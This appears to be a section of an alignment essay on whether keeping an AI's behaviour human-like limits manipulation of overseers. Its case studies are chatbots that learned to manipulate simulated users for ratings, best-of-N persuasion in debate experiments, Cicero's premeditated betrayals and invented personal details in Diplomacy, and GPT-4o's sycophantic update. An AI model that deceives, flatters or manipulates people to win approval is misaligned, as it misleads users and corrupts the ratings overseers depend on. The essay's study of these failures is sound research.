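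In another experiment, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they tended to rate the chatbot highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users took the risk. The researchers admit this setup is unrealistic, but it is a clear case of a chatbot changing what someone does in order to improve a later rating, which it could not do by giving a single answer to a paid judge.

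Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behavior. Training on longer conversations, with up to ten steps, did not make the behavior much worse. However, the researchers found this training unstable and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' results as supporting evidence from real people. They argued that paid judges should be harder to exploit than users because a model cannot tailor its answers to a judge it knows nothing about. The argument is plausible, but the reanalysis has since weakened the evidence they cited for it.

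### Choosing the most persuasive argument

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied judges who had to rely on an AI adviser. The stories and questions came from the same reading benchmark, but only the advisers saw the story. The judge had to choose between two possible answers.

In the consultancy version, a single adviser argued for an answer assigned by the researchers, which was wrong half the time. In the debate version, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers. Advisers could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

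The researchers used best-of-N to make the advisers more persuasive. An adviser drafted several versions of each argument, and another model, which could not see the story either, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. With 16 drafts, the chosen argument diverges from the adviser's ordinary arguments by at most 1.8 nats, or 5.5 nats over the three rounds of a conversation. These limits are relative to a model already instructed to win the judge over, so they restrict only how much selection adds.

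With a single adviser, stronger selection made the judge less accurate. Selection helped advisers more when they defended a wrong answer than a correct one. The researchers suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers but poor at arguing for wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the deceptive arguments.

In debates, stronger selection made the judge more accurate. Both debaters became more persuasive, but the one defending the correct answer gained more. It could quote the story to support its case and point out what its opponent had left out.

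GPT-4-Turbo was the judge in these tests of selection. The researchers also recruited people, kept 21 of them after a training phase, and had them judge advisers that all used best-of-16.

| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

The human judges saw only best-of-16 arguments, so the experiment cannot show whether selection made them more or less accurate. They did resist a fair amount of bad advice. A judge who always believed a single adviser would be right half the time, but these judges were right 78% of the time. If they accepted 95% of the correct advice, for example, they also accepted 39% of the wrong advice.

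Judges were less accurate when advisers could only make arguments and couldn't support them with genuine quotations. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had chosen weak quotations. When they were misled by a single adviser, it was most often because they hadn't drawn out the passages that would have exposed it.

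These results support Christiano's early hope that a rebuttal from another AI system would expose an attempt to deceive the operator. They also show that whether the fourth premise holds depends partly on the procedure. The same judge, with the same amount of selection for persuasiveness, made small errors under one procedure and large errors under another.

The advisers' only advantage in this experiment was that they had read the story. A judge who could not follow the reasoning, or had no trustworthy source of quotations, might gain much less from a debate. The researchers also warn that RLHF had made their models tend to be honest, and that debate might not work as well with deceptive models.

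### Does a human-like system have only human powers of persuasion?

One hope behind keeping an AI's actions human-like is that a system that talks like a person will be no more persuasive than a person. Experiments on persuasion are relevant to this hope, but they measure changes of opinion, which differ from deceiving an overseer. An overseer who approves a wrong answer has made a mistake, but someone who changes their mind about a tax after talking to a chatbot may have been misled or may have heard a good argument.

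In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues trained systems to change people's political opinions. They used 56,283 conversations on 707 issues to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would shift a person's belief. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

Training the chatbots for persuasion and selecting the most persuasive of several drafts (best-of-N) could make them substantially more persuasive, and larger models were also more persuasive. The researchers suggest that selection may help less in models with the most advanced post-training, because their drafts are more alike. The same would apply to any system trained to answer consistently, since selection helps only when the drafts differ.

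The chatbot in this study was rewarded for changing people's opinions, and those people were not overseeing it. The researchers wanted it to be persuasive, so they were not deceived when it was. Choosing the best of 12 drafts limits each reply to a divergence of about 1.6 nats from the chatbot's ordinary replies, but the study was not designed to test whether a tighter limit would make the chatbot less persuasive.

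In principle, a system could be more persuasive than people while saying only things a person would say, by choosing the right thing more reliably. Suppose a conversation takes five replies, and a person's replies vary in quality independently of one another. All five will be among that person's best tenth in only one conversation in 100,000. If a system drafts 12 replies at each turn, with the same range of quality as the person's, and an accurate evaluator picks the best, all five will be in the top tenth in 19% of conversations. Selection makes any given reply at most 12 times as likely, so each is still one the person might have given, even though the person would almost never produce the whole conversation.

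As with manipulation that takes several messages, a limit on whole conversations would be much stricter. If the system drafted 12 conversations and kept the best, the one it kept would contain five excellent replies at most 12 times in 100,000. On average, it would be better than about 92% of the person's conversations, which is persuasive but well within the human range. Drafting whole conversations is hard in practice because a real listener's responses are not available in advance. A developer could simulate the listener, but the choice would then be only as good as the simulation.

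The choice of reference conversations also matters. A limit based on professional fundraisers permits much more persuasion than one based on ordinary people. A model trained on a large body of text has learned from both, and when instructed to be persuasive, it may already write more like the fundraisers before any selection begins. Human-likeness can therefore keep persuasion near a human level only if the limit covers the whole conversation and is based on people whose influence the developer would accept.

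## Two systems used by the public: Cicero and GPT-4o

Meta built Cicero to play the board game Diplomacy. In 2022, Cicero negotiated with people in an online league under an explicit constraint to keep its actions human-like. Nobody told its opponents that one of the players was a machine.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their moves at the same time. No agreement is binding. Players can rarely make progress alone, so they need allies. But only one player can win outright, and alliances often end in betrayal.

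Meta kept Cicero's play human-like so that people could cooperate with it, a reason that had little to do with preventing manipulation. An AI system that learns only by playing against copies of itself can develop habits that make no sense to human allies. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe an earlier system that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several human players.

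### How Cicero chose its moves

Meta trained a model to predict people's moves from the board and the conversation so far. Cicero's planning method, called piKL, assumed that each player $i$ balances expected score against closeness to those predictions:

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score given what everyone else does, $\tau_i$ is the model of human play, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$ in RLHF. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average is one seventh, or 14.3%.

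Cicero predicted its opponents using values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.3, to allow for both players who follow convention and players who calculate. If one move is worth one percentage point more than another, that difference raises the odds of the better move by only 3% when $\lambda$ is 0.3, but multiplies them by about 22,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.001.

For its own move, Cicero chose the action $a$ that maximized $u_i(a) + 0.003 \ln \tau_i(a)$. A policy that always plays $a$ has a divergence of $-\ln \tau_i(a)$ from the human model, so this is the same trade-off with $\lambda = 0.003$.

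The penalty gave Cicero a weak incentive to keep its promises, because the human model assigns high probability to moves that players have just agreed to make. Suppose Cicero has promised to support England, and the model assigns 90% probability to that move and 1% to an attack on England. Cicero will attack if doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.003 × ln 90, or about 1.35 percentage points, so the gain from a betrayal could easily outweigh the penalty. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the penalty made Cicero prefer moves consistent with its dialogue when several moves had similar predicted values.

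Staying close to human play made Cicero's planning method stronger. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested the method on Diplomacy without dialogue. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, it scored about 5% better than planning with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, it predicted human moves as well as a pure imitator and played significantly better. When Meta later trained Cicero through self-play, it measured the penalty from the same human model in every round, so small changes could not add up to unlimited drift.

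### How Cicero wrote its messages

Cicero's messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Meta trained it on internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games between people. The model wrote each message to fit an "intent," a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was addressing.

Meta used a second model to label each of the language model's training messages with the moves that the message implied. Because human players lie, these could differ from the moves the sender went on to make. Meta trained the second model after removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. If a player had falsely promised support, the label would usually include that support, so the language model would learn to make the promise when support was planned. The lies stayed in the language model's training data, but many served as examples of honest messages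 because their labels matched what the player had promised.

Cicero based its messages on the move it currently planned to make, but it had more freedom in choosing which move to suggest to the other player. It considered moves that were at least a tenth as likely as the most likely move, according to both its model of human messages and its prediction of the recipient's behavior. It then chose the one that was best for itself. Each suggestion was plausible for a human, but Cicero could make it much more often than people do. If people made their most common suggestion 50% of the time, Cicero could always make one that people make only 5% of the time.

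Sixteen classifiers then checked the language model's messages for nonsense and together rejected about half of them. Another filter checked for messages that contradicted Cicero's plan, but in a test it caught only 65% of them.

A third filter estimated how each of eight draft messages would affect Cicero's score. When the estimates differed enough, which the researchers expected about 15% of the time, Cicero discarded the worst three drafts and sent one of the other five at random. This is a quantilizer with $q$ equal to 5/8, so the filter could make a given message at most 1.6 times as likely. The researchers preferred this to always sending the top-scoring draft because they wanted to prevent blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. One such blunder was telling an opponent about a planned attack, so the filter favored discretion and did not teach honesty either.

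Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and had an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. During the games, no player sent a message suggesting they thought Cicero was a machine, although one mentioned a suspicion afterwards. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

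### Meta's honesty claims and the transcripts

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners," and Meta's website presented honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, said that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab," according to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a LessWrong post. Lewis added that Cicero's messages matched its current plans but that it sometimes changed those plans.

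In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts and found several deceptions that Meta's paper had not reported. In one game, Cicero, playing France, planned an invasion of the North Sea with Germany. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this deception premeditated because Cicero planned the attack before making the promise.

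Lewis's explanation could still be true. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it might have intended to help England when it made the promise. Or it might have sent a message that contradicted its plan and that the filter failed to catch. We can't tell which happened from the messages alone. *We need to talk about Cicero*, another LessWrong post, accepts that the plan could have changed between messages but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. England's player was misled either way, and Cicero did not warn them that its plan had changed.

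*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* also quotes the writer Gwern, who argued that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property." A planner that estimates long-term scores can favor positions from which betrayal will later help it, even if every message honestly reports its current plan. This is plausible for Cicero's choice of moves and suggestions, but its language model did not learn from the results of games, because simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation.

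Another deception came directly from imitating people. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Many people could say this truthfully, but an AI system cannot. The developers knew that the language model tended to invent details about a personal life, because players often discuss theirs, and they had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. A human-likeness constraint makes this kind of falsehood more likely.

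Park and colleagues chose striking examples and did not measure how often Cicero deceived people. Their examples show that a human-like AI can still manipulate, at least where the people it imitates bluff and betray each other, but they do not support the stronger description of Cicero as "an expert liar."

### Was Cicero more deceptive than people?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which people filled 69 of the 168 places and Cicero filled the rest. Cicero won 20 of them. The human players entered their planned moves before each negotiation, so the researchers could check whether the conversation changed anyone's mind. A program extracted promises and suggestions from the messages and compared them with the final moves. The program counted a promise as broken even if the sender had honestly changed plans, so Cicero's broken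 promises would be counted even if Lewis's explanation were correct.

| | Person to person | Person to Cicero | Cicero to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a commitment the sender broke | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 21.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 7.1% | Not applicable | 14.4% |

Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did and was about half as successful at persuading them. Jonathan May, who worked on the study, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous."

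The figures for broken commitments are rough. When the researchers checked a sample, only 51% of the cases the program had flagged were real, and it had missed 29% of the real ones. The program could not detect a false promise of alliance or a deception that developed over a long conversation, and these include some of the examples from Park and colleagues. The persuasion measure was more accurate, but the players knew that Cicero was in the game and became fairly good at identifying it, so some of its suggestions may have failed because people distrusted a machine.

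Human players were poor at judging who was lying. They thought Cicero lied twice as often as other humans did, although it broke fewer commitments. Players also marked their own lies, and the recipients identified only five of the 45 lies told to other humans. An overseer who had to spot deception from messages like these would probably miss most of it too.

Cicero's weak persuasion is unsurprising, since it considered only the current turn when planning what to say and wasn't trained to build relationships. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero with different abilities to communicate. The most helpful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centers, which was too little to distinguish from zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Messages may matter more in games with people, but Cicero seems to have won mostly through tactics.

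Cicero's low rate of broken promises can't be attributed to the human-likeness constraint, because Cicero also had a separate mechanism to make its messages match its plans, and nobody compared its honesty with and without the constraint. Adam Lerer, another of its developers, said the team had abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would damage later cooperation. A system that could judge this better might lie more selectively and more successfully while staying just as close to human play.

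Cicero's opponents were also not its overseers. Its training rewarded a high score in the game, and players' opinions of its messages did not affect that reward. Its deceptions therefore show what a human-like system may do to people whose interests conflict with its goal, but not whether keeping its actions human-like would protect a person whose approval is the goal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

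ChatGPT's users help oversee the model they talk to, because OpenAI uses their ratings in training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions."

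By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had realized that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter explanation.

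OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made it worse.

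An example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal deducts 1 point for agreeing with a user's false belief, while user ratings add 2 points. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, agreeing lowers the total by 0.4 points. If they make up half, agreeing raises it by 0.5 points. With a KL penalty of 0.5 per nat and a reference model that agrees 20% of the time, the first mixture would lower agreement to 10% and the second would raise it to 40%, because changing the weights reverses the sign of the covariance between reward and agreement.

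#### Why testing did not stop the release

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company also tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. The results suggested these users liked the update.

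This trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. If users had rated flattery highly during training, they would probably do so in the trial too.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

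The testers' doubts are some evidence that people can recognize excessive flattery, even when ratings reward it. OpenAI's staff also noticed the problem within days of the release, with help from user feedback. But this case was unusually obvious. A smaller increase in agreement with users might have produced the same good ratings without making any tester uneasy.

#### Was there a KL penalty?

OpenAI does not mention a KL penalty, a reference model or any other limit on how far training could move GPT-4o from its starting point in either of its accounts. It had used a KL penalty for InstructGPT three years earlier, but may not have used one here. If it did, either the penalty was too weak to prevent the change, or the starting model already flattered users enough that a small divergence could make the flattery much worse. In the example with two reward signals, the rise from 20% to 40% agreement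 requires a divergence of only 0.11 nats.

In the GPT-4o case, pressure for approval produced flattery that sounds human, but we can't use the case to measure how well a human-likeness constraint works. The role of user ratings is also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of each change. OpenAI's explanation is more credible given the experiments in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users for a thumbs up.

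#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to testing models before release, and explain its updates more fully. These measures mostly improve the evaluator and the people who check it, and none depends on keeping the model's behavior human-like.

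OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This could help if people come to regret following flattering advice. But Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to return to a sycophantic chatbot, so a measure based on whether users return could reward flattery too.
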